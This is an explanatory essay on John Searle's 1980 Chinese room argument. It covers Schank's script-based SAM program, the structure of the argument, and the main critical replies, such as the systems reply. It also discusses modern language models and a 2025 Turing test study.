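# John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) and the original Chinese room argument

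## What was Searle arguing against?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a computer program, however good, is never enough by itself to make a machine understand anything. He held that brains do produce understanding, and concluded that they cannot do so just by running a program.

Searle (1932–2025) was an American philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. His paper appeared in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, which prints its main articles with comments from critics. It contains the thought experiment now known as the Chinese room, in which Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself answering questions in Chinese by following English rules for handling the characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* ranks it among the best-known arguments in recent philosophy. Searle aimed it at specific claims that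 AI researchers were making in the late 1970s, or that he took them to be making, and the argument is hard to judge without knowing those claims.

### Strong and weak AI

Searle began by distinguishing two views of computer models of the mind, which he called weak AI and strong AI. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Writing a theory of memory or language as a program forces the theorist to be precise, and running the program tests the theory. Searle had no objection to this view. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. On this view, the program is itself a psychological explanation, not just a way to test one.

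For a program that answers questions about stories, strong AI implies that the machine literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. Either claim could be true without the other. A machine might understand stories in a way no human does, in which case its program would explain nothing about people. Or a program might correctly reproduce the steps of human thought while the machine running it understood nothing. Searle thought the work he was examining supported neither claim, and he addressed them separately.

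Searle's central proposition is that instantiating a program is never sufficient for intentionality. A physical system instantiates a program when it carries out the program's steps, whatever it is made of, so an electronic computer and a person with pencil and paper can instantiate the same program. Intentionality is the property that some mental states have of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, while a vague anxiety with no object lacks intentionality. Understanding a story about a restaurant requires intentionality because it involves having thoughts about restaurants.

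### How the Yale programs answered questions about stories

Searle's main example was the work of Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, and his colleagues, who included the social psychologist Robert Abelson. He chose it because he knew it better than similar work and thought it a clear case. He said his argument did not depend on the details of that work and would apply equally to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for following typed instructions about toy blocks, to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program, and to any simulation of the mind on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The details still help in understanding the Chinese room, because Searle modelled it on them. He imagines being handed a "script", a "story" and "questions", all in Chinese.

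Schank's group started from the fact that stories leave most things out. People who hear that a man ordered a hamburger, was pleased with it and left a large tip will say that he ate it, although the story doesn't mention eating. Schank and Abelson's explanation was that people store descriptions, which they called scripts, of how familiar occasions normally go. In the 1975 paper *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank sketched the restaurant script from the customer's point of view. It has four roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier), a purpose (to get food, and so become less hungry and more pleased), and four scenes.

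| Scene | Events, with the notation for each |
|---|---|
| Entering | go into the restaurant (PTRANS), find a table (MBUILD), go to it (PTRANS), sit down (MOVE) |
| Ordering | receive the menu (ATRANS), look at it (ATTEND), decide (MBUILD), tell the waitress (MTRANS) |
| Eating | receive the food (ATRANS), eat it (INGEST) |
| Exiting | ask for the check (MTRANS), tip the waitress (ATRANS), go to the cashier (PTRANS), pay (ATRANS), leave (PTRANS) |

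The capitalized terms come from conceptual dependency, Schank's scheme for recording what a sentence means independently of its wording. The scheme uses a small set of basic acts, including PTRANS (changing place), ATRANS (changing possession), MTRANS (passing on information), MBUILD (forming a thought), and INGEST (taking something into the body). "John walked into the diner" and "John came into the diner" both reduce to the same PTRANS, so the script needs only one entry for them.

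A script is a causal chain in which each event creates the conditions for the next. The chain can branch. For example, a customer may pay the waitress instead of the cashier, or take food from a cafeteria counter instead of ordering it. The branches meet again at the events Schank considered essential to a restaurant meal, which were eating and paying.

SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) was the program that applied scripts to stories. A parser turned each English sentence into conceptual dependency notation, and the script applier compared the result with the patterns in its scripts. When it found a match, it brought in that script, assigned the people and things in the story to the script's roles, and predicted what would come next. As more sentences arrived, it located each one in the script and filled in the events between them. This produced a single structure, causally linked throughout,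 that contained everything the story stated and much that it left unstated. Other programs used this structure to print a summary, a paraphrase (in Chinese as well as English, for at least one story) or answers to questions.

SAM's question answerer did more than look up facts; it also used the script to decide what an answer should include. In *What Makes SAM Run?*, Lehnert describes a story in which a hostess hands John a menu. Asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM printed "No, the hostess gave John a menu." A bare "no" would have been correct but unhelpful. The fuller answer came from a rule that compares the question with the script. The script specifies that the customer gets a menu but leaves open who brings it, so the answer supplies the open part, on the assumption that this is what the questioner wants to know. Sometimes the script specifies everything in the question, as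 with "Did John pay the check?" A "no" then means that an expectation has failed, and the natural follow-up is to ask what went wrong.

Searle gives two stories as an illustration, both about a man who orders a hamburger. In the first, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the second, the hamburger pleases him, and he leaves the waitress a large tip before paying his bill. Each story is followed by the question of whether the man ate the hamburger, which is not stated in either one.

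A program like SAM reaches "no" for the first story roughly as follows. The parser turns the man's arrival into a PTRANS with a restaurant as its destination, which matches the opening event of the restaurant script. The applier brings in the script, makes the man the customer and, once he orders, makes the hamburger the food. It adds that he found a table, sat down and looked at a menu. The arrival of the hamburger matches the first event of the eating scene, and the script now predicts INGEST. But the next inputs are that the food is burned and that the customer leaves in a rage. The script also contains side paths for common problems. Under Lehnert's rule for these paths, an interference predicts either a resolution or a consequence, and an angry exit is a consequence. The applier therefore follows a path in which the customer gets bad food and leaves, which includes no INGEST and no payment.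 To answer the question, the answerer looks for an event of the man eating, finds none, and prints "no", with the burned food available as the reason.

The second story goes straight from the hamburger to the tip, and nothing in it interferes with the applier filling in the events that normally come between them. These include INGEST, so the answer is "yes".

SAM handled a story very like this. The course slides *Understanding Connected Text* reproduce its answers about John, who asks for a hamburger because the restaurant has no hot dogs, gets a burnt one and leaves. When asked why John did not eat the hamburger, SAM replied that it was overdone. When asked whether he paid the check, it replied that he did not, because he was angry about the hamburger and so left. The story doesn't mention anger or whether he paid.

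A person would give the same sort of answer, so it is easy to see why people used the word "understand". But the range was narrow, because someone at Yale had to write the path for bad food in advance. Lehnert describes a story in which a waiter drops a hamburger on the floor and John eats it anyway. A human reader concludes that John must not have known. Lehnert classed answers like that as lying outside the script, and counted the recognition of unusual events among the problems that were far from solved. Scripts also didn't help with Schank's example of a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson accepted that nobody could write a script for every story and proposed more general mechanisms for goals and plans. Matching a story to a script could also go badly wrong. Given a headline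 about a pope's death "shaking" the Western hemisphere, FRUMP, another script-based program, reported an earthquake.

Matching is all that happens at every stage. The applier has to detect that a pattern from the parser has the same form as a pattern in the script. A programmer reads INGEST as eating, but the program would run the same way if the programmer replaced that word everywhere with a nonsense string. Searle calls this formal symbol manipulation, meaning that the program handles symbols by their shape alone. The rules for arranging and transforming symbols are their syntax, and what the symbols mean is their semantics. Searle objects that SAM, like any other program, has a syntax but no semantics.

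### Did anyone hold strong AI?

Searle added a note to his statement of the two claims, saying he did not mean that Schank himself was committed to them, which leaves it somewhat unclear who was.

Schank's group did use the word "understand". Schank and Abelson's *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) describes SAM as able to use scripts to understand. In a 1978 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank wrote that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge." (The encyclopedia notes that the paper's title attributes understanding to the computer, while its text attributes it to the program.) The introduction to Schank and Abelson's *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding* (1977) is more guarded, saying that people and machines share the problem of making sense of what they are told, "each in their own way".

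It is unclear how much we can infer from researchers' use of mental words, since they, like everyone else, use them as shorthand. Searle himself remarked that we say an automatic door knows when to open, and that nothing follows from our saying it. He wrote that if SAM understood stories only in the sense that the door understands, the issue would not be worth discussing.

In a commentary printed with Searle's article, Schank put himself in the weak AI camp, saying that none of his programs could yet be said truly to understand. He conceded less on the second claim, about explaining people, and cited psychological experiments in support of scripts. His references include half a dozen works of psychology, on subjects such as adults' memory for typical and untypical actions and children's accounts of familiar events. In one of these works, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) treated scripts as structures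 in human memory. On their account, a single line about John in a restaurant calls up the whole script in the reader's mind. A sign of this is that the reader can say whether John ate and whether he received a bill.

Memory experiments of this kind are compatible with weak AI, since they test a hypothesis about people that a program helped to make precise. They could show that people organise what they know about restaurants in something like script form. Strong AI also requires that understanding the story consists in working through the script, which memory experiments cannot show.

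Schank's "yet" also leaves open the possibility that a later program could understand. Strong AI, as Searle defined it, concerns a computer with the *right* program. Someone could therefore give up the claim about SAM and still accept strong AI, if they thought that existing programs were too partial to understand anything and that a sufficiently complete one would. Schank's disclaimer is compatible with that position, whether or not he held it.

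Searle found a plainer commitment to strong AI in Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. By his account, they wrote in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of human beings, and he said he liked how straightforward this was. A believer in weak AI could also have chosen the title of the paper he cites, *GPS, a program that simulates human thought*. But he also reports Newell's 1979 view that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system, which is hard to read as a claim that computers are just useful tools. John McCarthy, another founder, was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats.

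The journal's editor came to think that Searle had described his opponents badly. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, complains that Searle gave the name "Strong AI" to a position that "no one was quite ready to own". He proposes restating it as computationalism, the theory that mental states are simply what occurs when the right program runs, on whatever hardware. Many people did hold that, and said so in print. Computationalism is one version of functionalism, according to which the causal role of a mental state makes it the state it is, whatever material fills the role. (Anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, whether it is wood or brick.)

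Harnad's restatement also includes the thesis that there is no better test for a mind than the Turing test. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed counting a machine as intelligent if its written conversation could pass for a person's. SAM was nowhere near passing, because it could answer questions only about stories that fitted its few scripts. But anyone who concludes that SAM understands because it answers questions about a hamburger well is reasoning as Turing recommended, on a very small scale.

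The charge that Searle was attacking a straw man has some merit if he was attacking the claim that SAM already understood stories as a diner would. But his argument needs to target the conditional claim that some program, once found, would be enough for understanding. That claim had serious defenders, so the charge fails there.

### A paper printed with its critics

Behavioral and Brain Sciences sends a draft of each main paper, or target article, to specialists in many fields, then prints their critiques with the article and the author's response. It calls this open peer commentary. Harnad recalls that Zenon Pylyshyn, an associate editor, secured Searle's paper in 1979 under a title that everyone involved has since forgotten. Harnad was unimpressed and saw it as one more "Granny Objection" to the idea that people are computers. But the referees liked it, and the journal accepted it under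 its present title and sent it to a hundred potential commentators.

The article is on pages 417 to 424 of the printed issue. Twenty-seven commentaries follow, though some secondary accounts give different numbers, and Searle's response, "Intrinsic intentionality", begins on page 450.

The objections therefore came in two rounds, first from AI researchers who heard Searle present his example in talks at several universities, and then from the commentators on the article. The article lists six replies from the talks and says where each came from. Most came from Berkeley or Yale, while M.I.T. and Stanford each shared in one. The commentators had read Searle's answers to these replies, so they could attack the answers as well as the original example. Some of his opponents had also helped him prepare. His acknowledgments thank several people for their patience with his ignorance of artificial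 intelligence, including Schank, Winograd and Robert Wilensky, who wrote a Yale program that handled stories about plans.

The journal kept printing commentaries and replies, including an exchange in 1982, and Searle wrote a new target article for it for the tenth anniversary. In 2001 Harnad judged that the 1980 paper was still the most influential the journal had published. He also had the impression that the overwhelming majority of those who had written about the argument thought it was wrong, including some who agreed with Searle that computers cannot understand.

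## What happens in the room, and what is it meant to prove?

Searle introduces the room to test a theory of the mind. He asks what it would be like if his own mind worked on the principles that, according to the theory, all minds work on. According to strong AI, SAM understands a story by matching it to a script. So Searle imagines doing SAM's job himself, in a language he doesn't know.

### The room

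Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and doubts that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing. Later they give him a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. Finally, they give him a third batch, with more English rules for relating it to the first two and for choosing which characters to hand back. He understands the rules because he is a native English speaker, but they identify the characters only by shape and don't include their meanings.

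The people outside have their own names for these things, which he never learns. The names match the parts of a program like SAM.

| In the room | The outsiders' name | In SAM |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese writing he starts with | Script | The stored restaurant script |
| The writing he correlates with it | Story | The story someone types in |
| The last batch of writing | Questions | The questions someone types in |
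| The characters he hands back | Answers to the questions | The printed answers |
| The English rules | Program | The script applier, question answerer and so on |
| Searle himself | | The computer |

Later retellings usually simplify the thought experiment. In a 1999 version quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle leaves out the story and describes a room with boxes of symbols and a rule book, where questions come in and answers go out.

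Searle also supposes that he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, a level SAM never came close to. This assumption prevents anyone from blaming the lack of understanding on poor answers.

The outsiders also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers the questions in the ordinary way. Searle says he adds this to complicate the story a little, but it also serves as a control. The man, the kind of task and the quality of the answers are the same in both languages, so they can't explain why he understands the English sentences and none of the Chinese ones. The English case is also a clear example of understanding to compare with the Chinese case.

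The English case is an imperfect control because Searle has spent his life using English with people and in restaurants, and he has no such history with Chinese. The comparison shows that the Chinese case lacks something the rules don't supply, but it can't show what is missing.

Others before Searle had imagined people doing a computer's work. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out, and wrote one that played chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the operator need not know how to play, or even that the symbols are chess moves. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. In Searle's version one person does everything, so he can say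 whether running the program has taught him any Chinese.

### Two conclusions of different strength

Searle draws a separate conclusion about each of the two claims of strong AI. He rejects the claim that the machine understands the Chinese stories. He says it is obvious that he doesn't understand a word of them, although he has the right inputs, outputs and program. He argues that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand them either. He calls the computer's understanding "zero", in contrast to his own partial understanding of German.

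Searle is more cautious about the claim that the program explains how people understand. If the program is not sufficient for understanding, it cannot be the whole explanation, but he accepts as an empirical possibility that it could be part of one. He also admits that he has not disproved the view that understanding English is just more symbol manipulation of the same kind. He finds that view incredible, and says that nobody has given "the slightest reason" to think programs are necessary for understanding or contribute to it.

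That last statement is too strong. The memory experiments that Schank cited are some evidence that people use something like scripts, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there was considerable evidence that mental processes involve manipulating symbols. Searle is not aware of following rules when he reads English, but people are not aware of how their own cognitive processes work, as Wilensky remarked in his commentary, so a program could be running in an English speaker without his noticing. The room therefore seriously challenges the idea that a program is enough for understanding, but it has little bearing on whether programs play some part.

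### The argument step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs the argument against the first claim roughly as follows, where C is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C such that anything that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

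The conclusion follows only if step 2 is true of every candidate for C, because step 1 is just the claim that some program would work. Step 1 also has to cover possible cases, not just actual ones, because step 2 is about what Searle *could* do. Supporters of strong AI should accept this, since they hold that understanding consists in running the right program.

Supporters may still object to the phrase "anything that runs C". Schank credited the computer with understanding in one place and the program in another. If the claim is that whatever carries out the steps understands Chinese, Searle's ignorance of Chinese refutes it, because he carries out the steps in the room. But a supporter could claim instead that running C creates understanding, without saying whose. Searle's ignorance would not refute that, because the understanding might belong to something else, such as the whole system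 of man, rules and paper. This is the most common reply to the argument.

Step 2 assumes that someone who follows English instructions is running C, which William Smythe questioned in his commentary. Searle has to interpret the rules, and can do so only because he already understands English, whereas a computer's hardware can perform a program's basic operations directly. Smythe thought the example therefore showed nothing about such a system. He also argued that a man who could run C directly would no longer be able to report that he didn't understand. Searle answered that a man wired to produce the right Chinese sentences automatically would still not understand them, and would only have stopped acting voluntarily. Who is right depends on whether this man could still notice the sentences and find them meaningless, and neither described the case fully enough to settle that.

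In 1991 Fodor went further and proposed that a system runs a program only if its symbols cause their effects directly, with no person in between. By this definition, Searle in the room isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. The definition is also a problem for strong AI, which was supposed to be the view that only the program matters, because it makes the way the program is carried out matter too.

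The word "thereby" also matters. Someone who handled Chinese characters for years might begin to guess some of their meanings. The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman suggested in his commentary that the man could soon learn what was going on if he had more information about how the symbols relate to the world. Searle agreed, but said that a man with this information would have more than the program, while according to strong AI the program is enough.

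Searle uses "understand" in its everyday sense. In 1978 Schank defined it more narrowly, saying that SAM understood a story if it could build a linked causal chain representing the events. By that definition SAM did understand stories, and the room presumably does too. Some critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, and that sometimes there is no fact about whether someone understands. He agreed, but said he needed only clear cases, such as his understanding of English and his complete lack of Chinese.

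The psychologist E. W. Menzel replied that what counts as zero understanding depends on the baseline, and asked why the baseline should not be a dog. Searle in the room would presumably answer Chinese questions much better than a dog would. But this compares only their performance, and Searle claims that perfect performance is possible without understanding.

### What Searle added later

Many readers know the argument in the form Searle published in 1984. There he argues that programs are purely formal (syntax), minds have contents (semantics), and syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so programs are not sufficient for minds. The room is meant to support the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. In the 1980 paper, Searle brought in syntax and semantics only near the end, to explain why the program fails to produce understanding, and didn't use claims about them as axioms.

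Searle also put more stress on consciousness later. In 2010 he wrote that the argument showed that programs are insufficient "for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia says that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this shift from understanding to consciousness.

Wilensky did raise the issue in 1980, however. He pointed out that the example would work equally well for undirected anxiety, which is not about anything. He concluded that the example depended on the subjective side of mental states and had nothing to do with intentionality. Searle agreed that he could have used pains, tickles or anxiety, but said he had chosen to attack strong AI where its supporters thought it strongest.

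### Why a better program would not help

Searle argues that a human being could follow any formal rules the programmers write and still understand nothing. Several commentators, including Schank and the philosophers Ned Block, Daniel Dennett and William Lycan, replied that Schank's program was too limited but that better ones would overcome Searle's objection. Searle labelled this reply "wait till next year". When Lycan said that the man in the room had the wrong program, Searle invited him to name the right one for the man to run instead.

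This is a legitimate way to argue. A mathematician can prove something about all triangles by reasoning about one, as long as the proof uses no feature that other triangles lack. Likewise, Searle's verdict must not depend on the program being crude, which is another reason to stipulate that its answers are perfect.

Unlike SAM, today's language models don't have their knowledge written in by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting text. But a trained model is still a list of numbers and a procedure for combining them with incoming text, also converted to numbers. In principle, a person could carry out the procedure on paper without knowing what language the text was in. So if the argument works against SAM, it also works against the claim that a language model understands just because of the program it runs. Appealing to training doesn't avoid the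 argument, because a person could, in principle, do that computation by hand too.

By the early 1990s, Andy Clark and Paul and Patricia Churchland were arguing that Searle was right about programs like Schank's but wrong about neural networks, which include language models, because neural networks do not apply rules to sentence-like symbols. But Searle's definition of "formal" requires only that someone can identify the symbols by their shape, and the numbers in a neural network meet it when written as numerals.

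In practice, nobody could run a modern language model by hand. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, contains 405 billion learned numbers and needs roughly two arithmetic operations for each to produce one token (a word or part of a word). At one operation per second, a single token would take more than 25,000 years. Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly can't cope with its surroundings. But Searle's claim is about understanding, and meeting beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. The philosopher Tim Maudlin also denied that slowness rules out thought.

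### Is it only an intuition?

The extreme slowness does give us a reason to doubt our judgment of such a strange case. Block wrote in his commentary that the argument depends on "intuitions that certain entities do not think", and that evidence can override intuitions. Dennett called it an "intuition pump" and thought he could produce the opposite intuition by changing the details. John Marshall pointed out that science has overturned firm intuitions before, such as the belief that tables are solid. Pylyshyn wrote that nobody can say precisely what entitles us to claim that people refer to things when they speak. He concluded that arguments that computers can't refer to things are usually arguments from ignorance.

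In 1990 the Churchlands compared Searle's argument to that of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker later explained that moving the magnet by hand produces waves too slow for us to see. In his view, Searle similarly slows computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

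Searle replied that his ignorance of Chinese is a plain fact about him, not just something he feels inclined to say, and that it remains a fact when someone gives him rules for handling the characters. He allowed that he could be wrong, as with any empirical claim. He might discover that he was a competent speaker of Mandarin, but someone would have to show that he unconsciously knew what many Chinese expressions meant. Larry Hauser objected in 2002 that even if it seems obvious to Searle that he understands nothing, it doesn't follow that he really understands nothing.

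Searle has the better argument here, at least about himself. If someone asked him in English what the last Chinese story was about, he couldn't say. This is ordinary evidence that he didn't understand it, and it doesn't depend on introspection. But the critics have a stronger case against the further claims that nothing else in the room understands Chinese, or that a computer running the same program wouldn't. Searle also treated it as a plain fact that thermostats have no beliefs, because we already know how they work, but we know much less about what understanding requires.

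### The Turing test

The example also challenges the Turing test. Searle says that two "systems", one answering in English and one in Chinese, could both pass even though only the English one understands. This conclusion is easier to defend than the one about strong AI. It requires only that something could give the right answers without understanding them, and many who think the right program would understand can agree with that. Georges Rey, for example, defended a computational theory of thought but denied that he therefore had to attribute thought to everything that passes the test.

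Searle calls the Turing test "unashamedly behavioristic and operationalistic". Behaviourists identify mental states with patterns of behaviour, and operationalists define a concept by the procedure for testing whether it applies. In Turing's defence, he wanted the machine hidden so that the judge would not be biased by what it was made of, and one can share that aim without being a behaviourist.

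The psychologist Howard Rachlin defended behaviourism, holding that the pattern of behaviour *is* the mental state. He wrote that if a robot passed every behavioural test, we should say that it understood a story even if we opened it up and found a man translating Chinese, a dog or a piece of stale cheese. Searle replied that, in his own case, there were often pains underlying his pain behaviour.

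Rachlin's tests required much more than typed answers. He expected the robot to laugh and cry in the right places, and perhaps to act differently later because of a story's moral. Searle in the room would fail such tests, since he can't act on a story he can't read. The Chinese room is therefore more effective against the view that good written answers are enough for understanding than against behaviourism as a whole.

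Researchers at Yale had made a related objection, which Searle calls the other minds reply. They argued that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves equally well, we must attribute understanding to it too. Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. What he attributes can't be just computation and its output, because these can exist without the mental state. He adds that cognitive science presupposes that minds are real, as physics presupposes that physical objects are.

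Searle is right that evidence of understanding is different from understanding itself, but he still has to explain why the same evidence should count for people and not for machines. He says we would stop attributing understanding to a machine once we knew that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. That is reasonable only if the room has already shown that a program is not enough for understanding, so it can't independently support that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the case of aliens who speak our language but don't share our biology. It would be strange to withhold judgment about whether they understood us until we had scanned their brains.

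The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that Searle's distinction would disappear if the performance went on long enough. In Rorty's view, if Searle trained for years until he could answer every possible question in Chinese, he would understand Chinese. Rorty wrote that fooling all the people all of the time no longer counts as fooling. He compared Searle to a Catholic who insists that a consecrated wafer has really changed, whatever it looks like and however people use it. Searle replied that any valid argument has parallel arguments with false premises, and that Rorty had not shown any of Searle's own premises to be false.

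Rorty's claim is plausible if Searle would pick up what the characters mean over the years, but then he would have learned more than the rules. If he would still have no idea what he was saying, Rorty is only claiming that performance is all there is to understanding, which Searle denies.

Language models have now passed a controlled version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had students and people recruited online judge five-minute text conversations, which each judge held with a person and a machine at the same time before choosing which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time with the same instructions. ELIZA, the 1960s program that Searle mentioned in 1980, was picked 23% of the time, slightly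 more than the 21% for GPT-4o, a far more capable model that had not been told to adopt a persona.

The low score for GPT-4o suggests that the test partly measures how well a system impersonates a person, rather than how well it handles language. A longer or harder test wouldn't settle Searle's question either, because he assumed that the room's answers were already as good as a native speaker's. He asked whether anything that produced those answers by running a program would have to understand them.

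## Could the whole system understand Chinese when the man does not?

The man in the room produces the Chinese answers using a ledger of rules, stores of Chinese characters, and pencils and scratch paper for his calculations. Many people told Searle that the man is only one part of a system that includes these things, and that the whole system understands the stories even though he doesn't. Searle called this the systems reply. Georges Rey later compared the man to a computer's central processor, which is also just one component.

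Searle attributed the reply to Berkeley, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he associated it with Yale. The Berkeley label is probably right, since two commentators who defended the reply also linked it with Berkeley, and one of them, Wilensky, worked there.

### Searle's four answers

Searle's main answer is to let the man memorise the rules and the characters and do all the calculations in his head. He can then work outdoors. The man now contains the whole system, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because every part of it is in him.

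Searle expected some people to reply that the man now has two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He says the two are not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and knows what a hamburger is, while the Chinese subsystem has only rules for putting one meaningless squiggle after another. He adds that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, since the man follows rules written in English.

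Searle also says the systems reply begs the question. The only reason he can find for thinking that the Chinese subsystem understands is that it gives the right answers and so passes the Turing test. Whether passing the test is enough for understanding is one of the points in dispute.

Finally, Searle argues that the reply has absurd consequences. If having an input, an output and a program in between is enough for understanding, then his stomach understands, because at some level of description it processes information too. Someone might object that the stomach takes in food, whereas the Chinese subsystem takes in information. Searle answers that neither the food nor the Chinese is information to him. Only the people outside find information in the characters, and they could treat his digestion as information too if they liked.

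The argument about the stomach is the weakest of these. Supporters of strong AI don't claim that running any program is enough for understanding. They can require a program that holds a fluent conversation in Chinese, and nobody has found a way to interpret digestion as such a conversation.

The charge of begging the question is fair against someone who says the system *must* understand because it passes the test. But Searle is the one claiming a refutation, so his opponents only need to say the system *might* understand. Wilensky claimed no more than this, calling the system a "candidate" for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a similar argument from 2009, in which Michael Shaffer held that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question but that a version about what is possible succeeds.

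### Can part of him understand what he does not?

In his memorising answer, Searle moves from "he doesn't understand Chinese" to "nothing that is part of him understands Chinese". Jack Copeland questioned this step in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese even if Searle didn't. He compared this to the way modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most people who can catch a ball couldn't solve such an equation themselves.

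Copeland also found a fallacy in the opposite direction, from part to whole. If the man in the original room doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the whole room doesn't. He thought this mistake was even more obvious in a later version, in which a gym full of people does the work.

Donald Walter, a brain researcher at UCLA, had made much the same point in 1980. Searle had called it absurd that a man and some equipment could together understand what neither understood alone. Walter answered that neither the metal strip in a thermostat nor the furnace can keep a house at a steady temperature alone, but together they do. He added that Searle can see, even though neither his retinas nor his optic nerves can see by themselves.

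These examples show that the inference from part to whole is invalid, but they don't show that the room understands. We can explain how the strip and the furnace together regulate the temperature, but nobody has explained how rules and paper could produce understanding. Walter's comparison also doesn't address Searle's reply that the man could memorise the rules, so that he is no longer just a part of the system.

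Copeland's cricket example is relevant to the memorising answer, though Searle could deny that anything in the brain literally solves equations. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, of the University of Sussex, accused Searle of assuming that no other mind could be based on his mental processes without his knowing. In an important concession, he replied that he didn't assume this and that, for all he knew, it was false. He assumed only that nobody can understand Chinese without knowing what any Chinese words mean, and he said this applied to any subsystems inside him as well.

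That assumption is hard to deny, but it isn't enough to defend the memorising answer. If there could be another mind in Searle's head without his noticing, then we can't tell from his own ignorance of Chinese words whether that mind knows them. He needs a separate reason to think it doesn't.

### Two interviews

Wilensky pointed out in his commentary that systems often run on other systems that can do less than they can. A computer's hardware may not be able to sort a list or multiply polynomials, although programs written for it can. He then imagined asking the man, to settle whether there is understanding. Someone hands him a note in Chinese that means "Do you understand Chinese?" He follows the rules and returns characters that mean "Of course I understand Chinese!", followed by a question about whether this is a joke. A heated exchange follows, and the questioner apologises. The questioner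 then asks the man in English whether he knows any Chinese, and he says no.

Wilensky concluded that the questioner has talked to two systems and that Searle confuses them. The man knows only about squiggles, while the Chinese speaker, if there is one, would know about hamburgers and have no idea that anyone was following rules about symbols. Wilensky thought the case was confusing because the man is capable of full understanding but uses only a small part of that ability, to manipulate symbols. If a simple device did the same work, people would be much less tempted to confuse it with the system it was running. He compared the thought experiment to the Great Roe, a mythical beast invented by Woody Allen, whose head and body belong to two different lions.

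Searle replied that the Chinese "yes" doesn't make the systems reply any more plausible, because the symbols still have no meaning for the subsystem that produces them. He also complained that Wilensky hadn't answered his objections about the differences between the subsystems, the Turing test and the stomach.

Searle is right that the Chinese interview is no new evidence of understanding, since he had already stipulated that the answers would be perfect. The English interview matters more, but the man's "no" is good evidence only about the man, not about anything else that may be running in his head. Searle's complaint is also partly unfair, because Wilensky answered the objection about the subsystems. He said that Searle was attributing what the man knows to the Chinese subsystem.

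McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compared the man to Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head to Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met", though he didn't list them. He noted that in Stevenson's story Jekyll and Hyde seem to take turns using one body, whereas in Searle's case one of them interprets a program that specifies the other. This arrangement is common in computing, where a program called an interpreter carries out the instructions of other programs. A chess program can play chess even though the interpreter running it contains no knowledge of chess.

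However, McCarthy rejected one part of strong AI, the claim that a program that understands would itself explain how people understand. He wrote that such a program is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is.

### Did Searle misread the reply?

In 1982 Searle reviewed *The Mind's I*, a collection in which Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter had reprinted his paper with a critical commentary. Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had "frankly misunderstood" the systems reply. Searle had mocked the idea that a person together with "bits of paper" might understand Chinese when the person alone didn't. Dennett thought the phrase made the rest of the system sound trivial. A program that could pass any Turing test would be enormous, so he suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

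Searle had told Dennett that no amount of paper adds to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had said it did. The claim was that the whole system has the power to understand, not that it gives the man that power.

They also argued over Dennett's 1980 statement that he understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle thought this was like saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't." Dennett replied in his letter that it depends on the verb. He said that a person enjoys pizza, but it would be foolish to look for the part of him that enjoys it.

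In his published answer, Searle accepted that a whole can have properties its parts lack. He gave the example of water, which is liquid though its individual molecules are not, and he thought mental states are higher-level features of the brain in a similar way. He objected that neither the man nor the larger system has any way to attach meaning to the Chinese symbols.

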